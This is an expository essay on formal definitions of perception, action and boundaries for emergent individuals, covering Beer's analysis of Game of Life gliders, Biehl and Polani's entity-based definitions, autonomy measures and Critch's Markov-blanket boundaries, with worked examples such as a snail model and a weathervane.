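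The derivation also explains what the members of the class have in common. They all satisfy the conditions for this particular glider to continue as that one, and there may be no simpler description. The conditions involve different parts of the ring for different classes. For example, square 1 is irrelevant to all four W classes, whereas square 13 must be ON for blue and OFF for the other three. Beer compares this to sensory surfaces that appear at different places around the glider, depending on its state and situation.

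### How much the class carries

Suppose that a W glider meets one of the settings it can survive, with all 72,440 equally likely. Singling out the setting takes log₂ 72,440 = 16.14 bits. The black, brown, blue and orange classes have probabilities of 0.115, 0.113, 0.291 and 0.481, which gives an entropy of

0.359 + 0.356 + 0.518 + 0.508 = 1.74 bits.

Each class leads to a single, distinct next configuration of the glider, so that configuration carries 1.74 bits about the ring. It carries none of the other 14.40 bits. An R glider retains even less, 0.90 of 14.46 bits.

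In these figures, each of the 16 configurations is a separate state, so a glider heading up and left differs from one heading down and right. Beer argues that this distinction may be the observer's rather than the glider's, since nothing inside a glider registers its orientation on the grid or which of two mirror images it is. If only the form counts, a glider has two states, W and R. The black, brown and orange classes then merge, since all three turn a W into an R, which reduces the six classes to four. The information that a W glider's next state carries about the ring falls from 1.74 to 0.87 bits.

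Beer nevertheless used the 16 states for most of his analysis, because orientation affects how a glider meets its environment later. This is reasonable for following a glider through a series of encounters, but it means that half of the 1.74 bits describes the glider's relation to the grid, which the glider could not detect by itself.

### The lethal settings

In Maturana and Varela's account, a system can know a setting only if it changes in response and survives the change, so it cannot perceive anything lethal. Beer therefore calls the settings that destroy both forms of the glider unknowable to it.

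However, the condition behind the sensor partition implies that the settings lethal to a W glider should form a cell of their own, because they all have the same effect on it, and this effect differs from that of, say, a blue setting. Gaul sorts the surroundings of a W glider this way, into the four survivable classes and a destructive one. Beer's mathematics also allows for this, because he adds a seventeenth state for the absence of a glider. No setting in his model brings the glider back from that state.

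Counting destruction as an effect is useful in practice because it gives every setting a place in the sensor partition. The partition then has eight cells. One contains the settings that destroy both forms, one contains the 1,148 that both survive, and the other six contain settings that only one form survives. If destruction did not count, the partition could compare only those 1,148 settings, because it has to cover every state of the agent, and they would all fall into a single cell.

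However, a perception ordinarily affects what the perceiver does next. Blue and orange settings lead to different later states of the glider, but after a lethal setting no glider remains. This is a good reason not to say that a glider perceives its destruction, but the lethal settings still belong in the calculation because avoiding them is informative. If all 16,777,216 settings are equally likely, a W glider that survives one step cannot have met any of the 16,704,776 that would have destroyed it. An observer learns 24 − 16.14 = 7.86 bits about the ring from the glider's survival alone, more than four times as much as learning the class then adds.

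### Imposed sequences of perturbations

Over several steps, the glider's state depends on what has happened to it. Beer first studied sequences of classes chosen from outside, as if an experimenter reset the ring before every step. A W glider can survive four classes and an R glider two. With the classes chosen this way, the glider survives any sequence that stays within these limits, and a suitable sequence of at most four steps can turn any configuration into any other.

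Starting from a given W configuration, there are 4 survivable sequences of one step, 10 of two steps, 28 of three, 76 of four and 208 of five. The ten two-step sequences all lead to different configurations, so someone who knows the starting configuration can work out the whole sequence from the glider's state. After three steps this is no longer possible, because there are 28 sequences but only 16 configurations.

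Beer measured the share of information about the sequence that the glider's state retains, assuming that all survivable sequences are equally likely. The state retains all of the information at first, but the share then falls steadily. After five steps, identifying the sequence takes 7.7 bits, but the glider's 16 configurations can hold at most 4. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences by about 2.7 without adding any configurations, so the share approaches zero.

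Different sequences can also lead to the same configuration. Beer gives two four-step sequences (blue, brown, green, grey and black, green, grey, blue) that turn the same starting configuration into the same final one. An observer who sees only the final configuration cannot tell which sequence the glider has undergone.

### When the surroundings obey the same rule

In an ordinary run of the Game of Life, the ring's squares follow the same rule as the glider's, and nobody resets them. The ring and the glider affect each other. To see what this coupling does, Beer set the ring once, left the rest of the grid empty and let the rule run.

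Of the 208 five-step sequences an experimenter could impose, only five can still occur. A sixth lasts two steps and ends with the glider's destruction. From the third step on, every perturbation a surviving glider meets is null, so it travels as if through empty space.

The number of settings falls even more sharply. A W glider survives the first step in 72,440 settings, but it survives the second in only 4,458 of them, a drop of 94 percent. After five steps 2,362 settings remain, and in 2,241 of these, about 95 percent, the glider survives for more than ten steps.

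Coupling also makes differences within a class important. Beer shows three runs that begin with brown settings. One glider survives for a single step, another for three, and the third indefinitely. All three settings have the same immediate effect on the glider, but they leave different surroundings behind. A partition is closed under the dynamics if the current class determines the probabilities of the next one. Beer's classes are not closed, because knowing that a setting is brown is not enough to tell what the glider will meet next. In the terms used for the snail, a two-step horizon splits the classes, because some of their members turn out to be fatal.

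The state of a coupled glider retains all the information about the sequence of classes it has met. Beer found this somewhat surprising and did not expect it to hold in arbitrary environments. It holds here because no two sequences lead to the same configuration within the first two steps, and only null perturbations occur after that. A null perturbation moves each of the 16 configurations to its normal successor, and no two configurations have the same successor. Gliders that are in different states after two steps therefore remain in different states forever.

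The record is perfect but short. If the five surviving sequences were equally likely, telling them apart would take only 2.3 bits, compared with 7.7 bits for the 208 imposed sequences. Coupling preserves the glider's past by leaving few possible sequences to distinguish. The record also covers only the classes, not the individual settings within them. Identifying one of the 2,362 original settings takes 11.2 bits, most of which the glider never carried.

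### Larger surroundings and other gliders

These results apply to a grid that is empty beyond the first ring. Adding a second ring of 32 squares around it brings the total to 56 squares and about 7 × 10¹⁶ settings. That was far too many for Beer to try them all, so he examined a sample.

The gliders in the sample had more varied histories. One went through a blue, a brown, a grey and two more blue perturbations before it disintegrated. Another went through two blue perturbations and an orange one, then travelled on undisturbed and left a block behind. A third went through three blue perturbations and produced a second glider, and the two moved apart. Blue perturbations often came in series, and gliders often left a single block behind. Beer looked at only a sample, so it is unclear how far these tendencies hold for gliders in general.

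Two gliders can meet in these larger surroundings, but each either destroys the other or has no effect on it. This is because every class except the two null ones requires ON squares in at least two separate places around the glider, and a single neighbouring glider touches the ring in only one place.

Two gliders can affect each other and both survive when there are some extra ON squares around them. Beer found a case in which a W glider undergoes a blue perturbation while its R neighbour undergoes a green one. Afterwards they travel together towards the lower right with their boundaries overlapping. Maturana and Varela would call the first exchange communicative, since each glider helps to change the configuration that the other enters next. All the later exchanges are null, so the coordination continues without any further influence that could correct it.

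A complete analysis is possible if the whole universe is small enough. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2020) describes both sides of the coupling in such universes with two graphs. One shows how each perturbation from the environment changes the glider, and the other shows how the glider changes the environment. A possible glider life must follow a path through both graphs at once, because the glider and the environment perturb each other. Beer derived all such lives and located them in the graph of every state the universe can pass through.

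The six classes describe how a glider would respond to a setting, whether or not that setting ever arises. The set of possible lives shows which responses actually occur, and in what order. A class could have thousands of members, none of which occurs in any life in a given universe.

In a small universe, the effects of a pattern's own activity can also return to it. Futility Closet describes a gun, a pattern that repeatedly emits gliders, on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The gliders travel round the grid and return to the gun as destructive perturbations. On an unbounded grid, the same gun would keep firing forever.

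### The viability constraint

A system's viability constraint is the line between surroundings it survives and surroundings that destroy it. Modellers usually draw this line themselves, for example by deciding that a simulated organism dies when its store of some chemical falls below a certain level. Ashby described such limits as bounds on a system's essential variables. In these models the equations would often continue to run beyond the limit, so the organism dies only because the modeller has defined that point as death.

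A glider's viability constraint does not have to be stipulated, because a glider can actually fall apart. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived the constraint from the way the glider maintains itself. They started from a network of processes. Each process is one application of the rule, which takes a square and its eight neighbours and produces the square's next state. A link joins one process to another if the second uses what the first produces. Where a process depends on the unknown surroundings, they left part of it open. The glider's full network has 352 processes and 5,912 links.

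Each process in the network fixes how its nine squares lie relative to one another, although the network does not list where anything is. An algorithm used these relative positions to fit the processes together and recovered 16 arrangements, one for each configuration of the glider. Merging the links between each pair of arrangements then gave a graph of the transitions that a glider can survive. This graph was identical to the one Beer had obtained in 2014 by trying every setting of the ring, which is strong evidence that the network captures what it takes to be a glider.

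To find the constraint, Beer and colleagues had to include the second ring, because a moving glider takes over some squares of the first ring, and the next state of those squares depends partly on the second. The glider and both rings cover 78 squares, 22 of which are the glider's own. Among the arrangements with a glider in the centre, about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ lead to another glider at the next step and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ lead to its destruction, so the glider survives in 0.13 percent of them. With the second ring empty, the share was 0.28 percent for the two forms together, so random surroundings further out cut the chance of survival by more than half.

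The W glider in the drawing shows why the second ring matters. Suppose all 24 squares of the first ring are OFF, and three ON squares lie in a row directly below 21, 22 and 23. Square 22 then has exactly three ON neighbours and turns ON. But the glider is about to move down, and 22 has to be OFF in its next configuration, so the glider is destroyed even though its first ring was empty.

Beer and colleagues conclude that a glider cannot sense the second ring, which is true in the sense that none of the glider's present squares touches it. But the second ring can determine within a single step whether there will be another glider. If perception covers every effect on the agent's next state, including destruction, the glider's partition has to classify the settings of all 56 surrounding squares. Beer sorts the settings of only 24 into six classes and assumes the rest are OFF. The correct partition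 depends on whether an effect on the agent means an effect on the squares it occupies now or on the glider that follows.

### Sensing the limits of survival

The second ring also bears on a dispute about what living things need beyond self-production, or autopoiesis. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis alone distinguishes only survival from disintegration, while organisms treat some survivable conditions as better than others. He therefore adds a requirement, adaptivity, which is a system's ability to register whether it is approaching the limits of its viability and regulate itself to stay away from them.

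Beer replied that a glider does more than separate the settings it survives from those that destroy it. It also sorts the survivable settings into classes, and the resulting states differ in how much they can withstand. A W glider survives more than three times as many settings as an R glider. This shows that a system can be more or less secure without any special mechanism, but it doesn't meet Di Paolo's requirement. A glider alternates between its secure and insecure forms even in empty space, and nothing in it acts to prolong the secure one.

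Beer and colleagues raised a different problem, with the definition of adaptivity itself. Whether a glider is about to be destroyed can depend on squares it does not touch, so it has no access to the limit it is supposed to monitor. They add that an agent may manage by sensing a condition that usually accompanies the danger, although behaviour based on such a substitute may be more fragile.

Gaul goes further and argues that a system cannot change its course with respect to a constraint derived from its own organisation, because the constraint already takes all its possible behaviour into account. If the system escapes, it was never on a fatal course. To speak of regulation, one has to divide the system into a regulator and the rest, and ask what would have happened to the rest alone. His argument is convincing for a glider, whose fate follows from the rule and the arrangement of the squares.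 It counts less against adaptivity in general, since a normal way to find out what a part is for is to compare the system with what it would do without that part. Whether a distinction matters for survival is a separate question, which a model of a foraging agent can address more directly.

Even a constraint derived from the glider's own organisation depends partly on a decision by the observer. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed as soon as anything disrupts its pattern. They point out that one could instead count it as surviving if it re-forms immediately after the disruption. Some settings would then be classed as survivable instead of lethal, although every square on the grid would behave as before.

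Settings with no glider in the centre can also produce one at the next step. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer studied how the number of gliders changes over time from a random starting grid, and explained the changes by the rates at which gliders form, persist and break up. If a new glider appears where another has just broken up, the rule does not determine whether the two are the same individual.

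## Patterns that move and change size

In the model of the snail, one variable M represents the snail at every time step. A glider has no such variable, because it occupies different squares at different times and never exists in many histories of the grid. Beer describes the surroundings relative to the glider, which accounts for its movement but requires a deterministic rule and knowing the glider's shape in advance. Biehl and Polani define perception more generally, for any suitable set of patterns, and allow for randomness.

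### Why a fixed variable fails

In his note on gliders, Biehl explains why M cannot be defined as the glider's current configuration and read off the grid. After 17 steps, a glider that starts near the top left of an empty grid will have moved down and to the right and will be in a particular configuration. Another grid can contain both the glider in its starting place and a second glider with the position and configuration that the first has after 17 steps. A function that finds "the" glider anywhere along its path would have to return two values for this grid.

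Another option is to treat each square at each time step as a separate variable and let the agent consist of different squares at different times. Krakauer and colleagues allow this, so the agent can move. But it then consists of the same squares at the same times in every history, including those in which the glider goes elsewhere or never forms. In his thesis, Biehl argues that a definition of an individual must not rule out anything that some agents do. Living things exchange the matter they consist of, and each might have taken another path or never existed.

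### Patterns and entity-sets

Biehl's solution is to represent an individual by values instead of variables. A spatiotemporal pattern assigns values to particular squares at particular times, such as "square 1 ON at time 0 and square 2 ON at time 1." A variable has a value in every history, but a pattern occurs only in some histories. A complete history is a pattern that covers every square at every time.

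Most patterns are not individuals in any ordinary sense. For example, half a glider together with half a distant block is a pattern. The modeller therefore chooses which patterns count as individuals, or entities, and these form the entity-set. The definitions of perception and action do not require a particular entity-set, so one can accept them without agreeing on what makes something an individual.

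One criterion for choosing the set is organisational closure, which Beer used to work out which squares belong to a glider. A pattern is closed in this sense if the processes that make it up regenerate one another. Biehl thinks this approach could be made fully formal, but only after further decisions about borderline cases, such as a pattern that briefly loses its closure.

His own criterion is complete local integration. The idea is that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble lasts for a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes, so finding one half makes it much more likely that the other half is there. Formally, a pattern x is an entity if

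p(x) / Π p(x_b) > 1

for every way of dividing it into two or more parts x_b, where the product runs over the parts. The logarithm of the smallest such ratio is the pattern's complete local integration.

Suppose two squares never change, and each is equally likely to start ON or OFF. The pattern "square 1 ON at times 0 and 1" has probability ½. Its two parts also have probability ½ each, so their product is ¼. The ratio of the pattern's probability to this product is 2, which gives an integration of 1 bit. The pattern "square 1 ON at time 0 and square 2 ON at time 1" has probability ¼, the same as the product for its parts. Its ratio is 1, so it is not an entity.

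The criterion also accepts some odd patterns that disappear for a step. "Square 1 ON at times 0 and 2" passes as easily as the version without a gap. Biehl found such entities in both of the small systems he examined and does not know whether they also appear in larger ones, which are hard to check. Three time steps of a seven-by-seven Game of Life already involve 147 variables, with about 10⁴⁴ possible combinations of values.

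### Perception, step by step

An entity already includes its whole future, so it lacks the range of possible next states that the snail's partition required. Biehl and Polani get the alternatives from other entities that have the same past.

In an invented example on a row of three squares, a patch at time 0 consists of square 1, which is ON, and its environment consists of squares 2 and 3. By time 1 the patch may have stayed (square 1 ON, square 2 OFF), grown (both ON), moved (square 1 OFF, square 2 ON) or ended (both OFF). The entity-set contains the patch that stays, the patch that grows and the patch that moves. The table gives the probability of each outcome, and its last column gives the probabilities of staying, growing and moving given that the patch continues.

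| Squares 2 and 3 at time 0 | Stays | Grows | Moves | Ends | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF, OFF | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| OFF, ON | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| ON, OFF | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | ¼, ½, ¼ |
| ON, ON | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

To find what an entity perceives at time t, Biehl and Polani proceed as follows.

1. Fix the entity's past, meaning everything in the pattern up to and including time t. For the patch at time 0, this is just "square 1 ON".
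2. Collect all the entities that have this past and still exist at t + 1. Here these are all three.
3. Group them by their next time-slice, the part of the pattern at t + 1. Here each entity forms its own group. If the row had a longer history, two patches might both grow at time 1 and differ only at time 2, and they would then belong to one group.
4. For each environment, compute the probability of each group and divide it by the sum over all groups, so that the results add up to 1. Leave out any environment in which none of the entities can continue.
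5. Put environments with equal results together. The resulting classes are the entity's perceptions.

The patch has two perceptions. One contains the two environments in which square 2 is OFF, and the other contains the environment in which only square 2 is ON. The patch therefore perceives the state of square 2 but not that of square 3. The environment with both squares ON belongs to neither perception because no patch survives it.

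The division in step 4 removes a large difference in the patch's chance of continuing. When square 2 is OFF, the patch continues with probability 0.8 if square 3 is OFF but only 0.4 if it is ON. The two environments still count as one perception because they differ only in how likely the patch is to continue. Beer's glider either certainly survives a setting or certainly does not, so in its case the definition only leaves out the lethal settings, as Beer does. When survival is probabilistic, the definition can merge a safe environment with a dangerous one. Counting the patch's end as a fourth outcome would avoid this and put all four environments in separate classes.

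### Entities with the same past

The calculation assumes that a patch has only one of its possible futures in any one history. Suppose the modeller describes the entities more loosely. Entity A is square 1 ON at times 0 and 1. Entity B is square 1 ON at time 0 and squares 1 and 2 ON at time 1. Because A does not specify the state of square 2, every history that contains B also contains A.

If squares 2 and 3 start OFF, A occurs with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and B with probability 0.2. Given that at least one of them occurs, A is certain and B has probability ⅓. These probabilities add to 1⅓, so they do not form a distribution over alternative futures.

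Biehl considers comparing an entity only with alternatives that exclude one another, but there may be several ways to choose them. The moving patch excludes both A and B, since its square 1 is OFF at time 1. In the three survivable environments, A is always three times as likely as the moving patch, so a comparison with A gives a single class and the moving patch perceives nothing. B is as likely as the moving patch when square 2 is OFF and twice as likely when square 2 is ON, so a comparison with B gives two classes. Whether the moving patch perceives square 2 would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice by the modeller.

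Biehl and Polani avoid this by requiring non-interpenetration, which means that two different entities with the same past up to some time must never both occur in the same history. The original three patches meet this condition because the patch that stays specifies that square 2 is OFF. Beer's glider also meets it when the grid beyond the ring is empty, because no setting produces two next configurations at once.

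Under this condition, an entity-set cannot contain both a pattern and a longer version of the same pattern, because they share a past and occur together. In effect, each entity has to cover a whole life. The condition also prevents a dividing bacterium from being treated as two entities, each consisting of the mother and one daughter, because the two would have the same past and both occur. One can instead treat the mother and her descendants as a single branching entity, which is how Biehl describes cell division, or end the mother's life at the division and let two new entities begin. The condition does allow a cell inside an animal to be an entity alongside the animal, provided their pasts differ. Biehl also considers a stricter condition that forbids any overlap, which would rule out such a cell.

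Complete local integration does not guarantee non-interpenetration. With the two unchanging squares, "square 1 ON at times 0 and 1" and "square 1 ON at times 0, 1 and 2" are both completely locally integrated, although they share a past and occur together. Biehl also studied a noisy version, in which the two squares keep their joint state with probability 0.97 at each step and switch to each of the three other joint states with probability 0.01. When he computed one entity's perceptions there with two different alternatives, the probabilities differed slightly, although in this small example the partition was the same. He suggests taking all the entities in a history from a single division of that history into parts, since such parts cannot overlap, but leaves this for future work.

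### The perception-action loop as a special case

The entity-set of the perception-action loop consists of every sequence of states the agent's memory M could go through. These sequences all occupy the same variables, so no two can occur in the same history, and non-interpenetration holds automatically. One of them always occurs, so the probabilities in step 4 already add up to 1.

The entities that share the agent's past are the sequences that agree up to time t. Grouping them by their next time-slice gives one group for each possible next state m′. The probability of a group is

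p(m′ | e, m, earlier states of M) = p(m′ | m, e).

The earlier states don't matter because the agent's next state in the loop depends only on the present states of agent and environment. Two environment states therefore belong to the same perception if they give the same p(m′ | m, e) for every m′.

Biehl and Polani conclude that their definition reduces to the usual one. More precisely, it reduces to the state-specific partition rather than the sensor partition, because it fixes the agent's actual past, including its present state m.

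The definition also leaves out environment states that cannot occur together with the agent's past. In the regular cycle of day and night, each state of the copier from the discussion of closure occurs with only one environment state. By this definition the copier therefore perceives nothing, although its sensor partition has two cells.

### Actions

Philosophers often distinguish actions from other events as those that an individual makes happen. In the Game of Life, or in any system with a fixed rule, a pattern cannot make anything happen beyond what the rule brings about. Biehl and Polani therefore start from how people use the word "action". People tend to call an event an action when they cannot see or do not understand its mechanism. They do not call a sunrise an action, because they can predict it. Biehl adds the example of lightning, which people once attributed to gods and now explain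 by electricity.

This suggests defining an action as an event that nobody in the environment could have predicted. An entity acts at time t if another entity exists, in another possible history, such that

- both entities occupy the same squares at time t,
- the rest of the world is the same at time t in both histories, and
- the entities differ at time t + 1.

This definition does not have to specify what an observer is. Any observer in the environment is part of "the rest of the world" and is therefore in the same state in both histories. Even an observer who once knew which of the two entities was present must have lost that knowledge by time t.

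When squares 2 and 3 are OFF, the patch can stay, grow or move. Whichever it does is an action, because the same environment allows the other two. Gliders also act. Biehl points out that the two glider configurations occupy the same 22 squares, counting the OFF squares around them, and differ in only two.

```
 . X .        . X .
 . . X        . X X
 X X X        X . X
```

In an otherwise empty grid, the two gliders have the same environment. One step later, the left glider has shifted one row down, while the right one has changed shape within the same three-by-three area. Each glider configuration has such a counterpart, so a glider crossing an empty grid acts at every step.

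Biehl and Polani distinguish two kinds of action. In a value action, the two entities occupy the same squares at t + 1 but with different values. In an extent action, they occupy different squares, as the two gliders do. Agents in the perception-action loop can only perform value actions, because M is always the same variable. Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents that can also perform extent actions are more capable.

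The definition is deliberately weak. An action need not serve a purpose, and a value action need not affect the environment. In the example of the two unchanging squares, a square that stays ON acts at every step, because in another history it stays OFF while the other square is the same. By the same reasoning, a stone lying still would be acting if something else could have been in its place. Biehl accepts such cases and, as with perception, uses goal-directedness to distinguish agents from other entities.

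### Actions and non-heteronomy

In the perception-action loop, the existence of actions is equivalent to a simple condition on entropy. Some action is possible at time t if and only if

H(M′ | E) > 0,

that is, if the environment's present state does not always determine the agent's next state.

An action exists exactly when H(M′ | E) is above zero. If there is an action, two histories with positive probability have the same environment state e at time t but different agent states at t + 1. Both agent states then have positive probability given e, so the next agent state is uncertain. Since e also has positive probability, this uncertainty makes the average H(M′ | E) greater than zero. Conversely, if H(M′ | E) is above zero, at least one environment state that occurs leaves two or more next agent states possible. Each of them belongs to some history with positive probability, and two such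 histories meet the definition of an action. If every environment state allows at most n next agent states, H(M′ | E) is at most log₂ n bits.

The quantity comes from Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, who proposed a measure of how far a system governs itself. Heteronomy is determination from outside, so a system is non-heteronomous if the environment's history does not fix what it does. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes the measure as a difference. With one step of history it is

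H(M′ | E) − H(M′ | M, E).

The term H(M′ | E) measures non-heteronomy. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that remains when the agent's own state is also known, which is pure chance. The difference is the part of the agent's behaviour that its own state accounts for.

For the snail, with new surroundings arising at random each hour, H(M′ | E) is 0.82 bits. Of this, 0.63 bits come from chance and 0.19 bits from whether the snail was in or out of its shell. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every step would have a non-heteronomy of 1 bit and an autonomy of zero. A deterministic system has no randomness to subtract, so its non-heteronomy and autonomy are equal.

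Both quantities can also be zero for a system that nothing outside controls. If the timer from the same discussion always starts synchronized with day and night, its next state is fully predictable from the environment's present state, so H(M′ | E) is zero and the timer performs no actions. H(M′ | E) is also zero for the copier, but there the environment causes the next state. If the timer could start in either state at any hour, H(M′ | E) would be 1 bit and the timer would act at every step, although its mechanism would be unchanged. Bertschinger and colleagues describe a related ambiguity for systems that interact with their environment, where correlations alone do not show which side caused them. They propose a causal version of their measure for cases where the structure of the interaction is known.

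### The problem of random events

A truly random event cannot be predicted from the environment, so the definition counts it as an action whenever it belongs to an entity. Biehl and Polani agree that this is counterintuitive. If a patch grows in one history but not in another only by chance, it seems wrong to credit the patch with the difference.

They reply that the choice of entity-set should exclude such cases. An event that is independent of everything else has no connection to the rest of a pattern, so a good criterion should not count it as part of an entity. They also expect random events to rarely help an agent achieve a goal, although they mention random number generators as a possible counterexample.

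Biehl's noisy pair of squares gives reason to doubt this reply. He found two entities that satisfy complete local integration and have the same state and the same environment at time 0. At time 1, one occupies the top square and the other the bottom square. Only noise can account for the difference, but under the definition both entities act. Complete local integration, which is meant to ensure that the parts of an entity belong together, therefore did not prevent a random change from counting as an action.

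Biehl considers four responses and finds problems with each. The first is to strengthen the criterion for entities, though it is already demanding. The second is to accept the result as an unfamiliar effect of judging patterns over their whole history. The third is to count random changes as actions and rely on goal-directedness to deny that the entity is an agent. The fourth is to require that the entity's present state help determine its next one, but he worries that this might make a separate notion of entity unnecessary.

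Requiring such a dependence seems the most direct solution, and in the perception-action loop the autonomy measure already captures it by subtracting chance. The requirement can still allow some randomness. For example, a footballer who picks a side at random for each penalty still acts, as long as the shots would be spread differently if the player were in another state, such as being injured. Entities would also still be needed, because we can't ask whether a moving pattern's present state influences its next one without first knowing which squares will belong to it at the next step.

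## Boundaries defined as Markov blankets

Many researchers define an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the agent's inside from everything else. Someone who knows the values of these variables can learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

### Statistical separation

Let X stand for the variables inside, Y for those outside and B for the blanket. The condition is

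p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) · p(y | b)

for all values, which is equivalent to I(X; Y | B) = 0.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a variable's blanket in such a network consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For example, suppose a geneticist wants to work out which versions of a gene a woman carries. Once the geneticist has test results for the woman's parents, her children and the children's father, results for her siblings and cousins add nothing. The father's results matter because, new mutations aside, any version that a child has and he lacks must have come from her.

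The condition treats both sides alike. It does not indicate which side is the agent, or in which direction influence flows.

### Viscera, boundary and environment

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, added a direction. He wanted a definition of a living system's boundary that would help with problems such as confining an AI system to a few channels. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, treats the world as a Markov chain and divides its full state into four parts:

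- the viscera V, which are the system's interior;
- the active boundary A, which the viscera mainly control and which he interprets as the system's actions;
- the passive boundary P, which the environment mainly controls and which he interprets as its perceptions;
- the environment E.

The four parts together account for everything in the world without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space. In a perfect boundary, the environment has no direct effect on V or A at the next step, and the viscera have no direct effect on P or E, so influence passes inward only through P and outward only through A.

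Real boundaries leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, gives the example of viruses in the air, which affect people in ways they cannot control. Critch therefore measures the leakage in each direction:

infiltration: I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration: I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

He combines the values for different times, for example by averaging them or taking their maximum. Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the next viscera and actions beyond what the system's present state, including P, already gives. Exfiltration is the corresponding quantity for the outside, so it would be above zero if someone could read a person's mind without observing anything the person did.

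Infiltration is closely related to the measure of informational closure used for the snail. If the whole system is M = (V, A, P), the chain rule gives

I(M′; E | M) = I(V′, A′; E | M) + I(P′; E | M, V′, A′).

The first term on the right is infiltration. The second is the information that arrives in the passive boundary, which Critch does not count as leakage. So a system with a perfect boundary can take in a lot of new information, as long as all of it arrives in P first.

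Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that preserve its boundary. He describes its behaviour with a decision rule, which gives the probabilities of the next V and A from the present V, A and P. Because the rule leaves out E, it can be exact only if infiltration is zero. If a bacterium's behaviour caused its membrane to burst, the bacterium would soon stop fitting any such rule.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, welcomed the definition but doubted that every boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part. When a hand presses on a table, for instance, both the muscles and the table control the hand. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a standard method of dividing credit among contributors, to assign each feature to whichever side controls more of it. Garrabrant found this too approximate. The assignment affects the measures, because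 the table's push on the hand counts as infiltration if the hand belongs to A and as perception if it belongs to P.

### What the boundary settles about perception

Suppose the environment has no direct effect on the viscera and the active boundary. Then

p(v′, a′ | v, a, p, e) = p(v′, a′ | v, a, p)

for every e. If we take V and A as the agent and sort the states of everything else, P included, two states with the same value of P always belong to the same cell. The sensor partition therefore has at most as many cells as P has values. In this sense, a perfect boundary is sufficient for perception, since no difference in the environment can affect the inside in a single step unless it is also a difference in P.

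The converse does not hold, because different values of P can affect the inside in the same way, and such values belong to one cell. Critch would count these values as different perceptions, but by Biehl and Polani's definition they are the same perception. Finding the cells requires comparing the probabilities p(v′, a′ | v, a, p) across values of p, and knowing that P is a blanket does not give those probabilities.

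A measured infiltration of zero also does not rule out direct influence. For example, day and night act directly on the copier from the discussion of closure, yet its infiltration is zero.

### Moving the boundary

An invented weathervane points north, east, south or west, which we number 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each minute it turns to the direction the wind had a minute earlier. A lamp indoors is on if the vane's number was odd a minute earlier, and off if it was even. Writing P for the vane, V for the lamp and F(E) for the present wind direction,

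P′ = F(E) and V′ = P mod 2.

The wind is equally likely to blow from each direction, and each minute's direction is independent of the last. What counts as perception depends on whether the agent is the lamp alone or the lamp and vane together.

| Agent | What the partition sorts | Cells after one step | Information per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Vane, wind and the rest of the outdoors | Vane north or south; vane east or west | 1 bit |
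| Lamp and vane | Wind and the rest of the outdoors | Wind north; wind east; wind south; wind west | 2 bits |

When the agent is the lamp alone, the vane is part of the environment. The lamp's next state depends only on whether the vane lies on the north-south or the east-west axis, so the partition has two cells. The present wind makes no difference, because its effect takes two steps to reach the lamp.

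When the vane is part of the agent, the current wind directly determines the agent's next state, and the partition has four cells, one for each wind direction. The lamp still responds to the vane, but one part of the agent is now influencing another, so the agent no longer perceives the vane's current direction.

The house is the same in both rows. The two partitions sort different sets of states, so neither refines the other. Moving the boundary changes both the set of states being partitioned and the distinctions drawn among them.

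The difference remains over a longer horizon. Over two steps, the lamp alone separates four classes of environment, because its next two states reveal the present axes of the vane and the wind. But it cannot separate a north wind from a south wind over any number of steps, because the vane passes on only the wind's axis and later winds carry no information about earlier ones.

The vane is a perfect passive boundary for the lamp, with zero infiltration and exfiltration. Both measures would still be zero if we defined the passive boundary as the vane's axis alone, P mod 2, and assigned the rest of the vane's direction to the environment. Critch's measures therefore do not determine which of the two is the boundary.

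They also depend on the time step. If someone recorded the house only every two minutes, the present wind would determine the axis that sets the lamp at the next record. The infiltration would then be 1 bit, although no influence has bypassed the vane. Critch leaves the question of how fine the time steps should be for future work and does not think it crucial, but in this example it determines whether the boundary looks perfect or leaky.

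### One moment or a whole history

Critch's measures compare one moment with the next. Much of the debate about Markov blankets concerns a stronger condition, that the inside and the outside are independent at a single moment given the boundary's state at that moment. This condition is important in neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which a persisting system with a blanket can be treated as if its internal states were making inferences about the outside.

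Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that there is rarely reason to expect independence given the present state of the sensors and actuators, but that under mild assumptions it holds given their history. The weathervane can illustrate the difference if a lake outdoors has waves that still run with the wind of two minutes ago. The lamp's present state depends on that same wind, but the vane has since turned to a newer one. The lamp and the waves therefore share 1 bit of information even when the vane's present direction is known. A record of the vane's past directions would be enough to work out the lamp's state, and the waves would add no further information.

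Aguilera and Buckley (2022) point out in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time. But living systems interact with their surroundings in loops and stay far from equilibrium, which creates couplings throughout system and environment. Aguilera and Buckley conclude that blankets are highly unusual and limited to particular cases. This is a serious problem for definitions that require independence at a single moment. It is less serious for Critch's definition, because infiltration is zero whenever the environment has no direct effect on V and A within a step, however strongly the inside and the outside are correlated.

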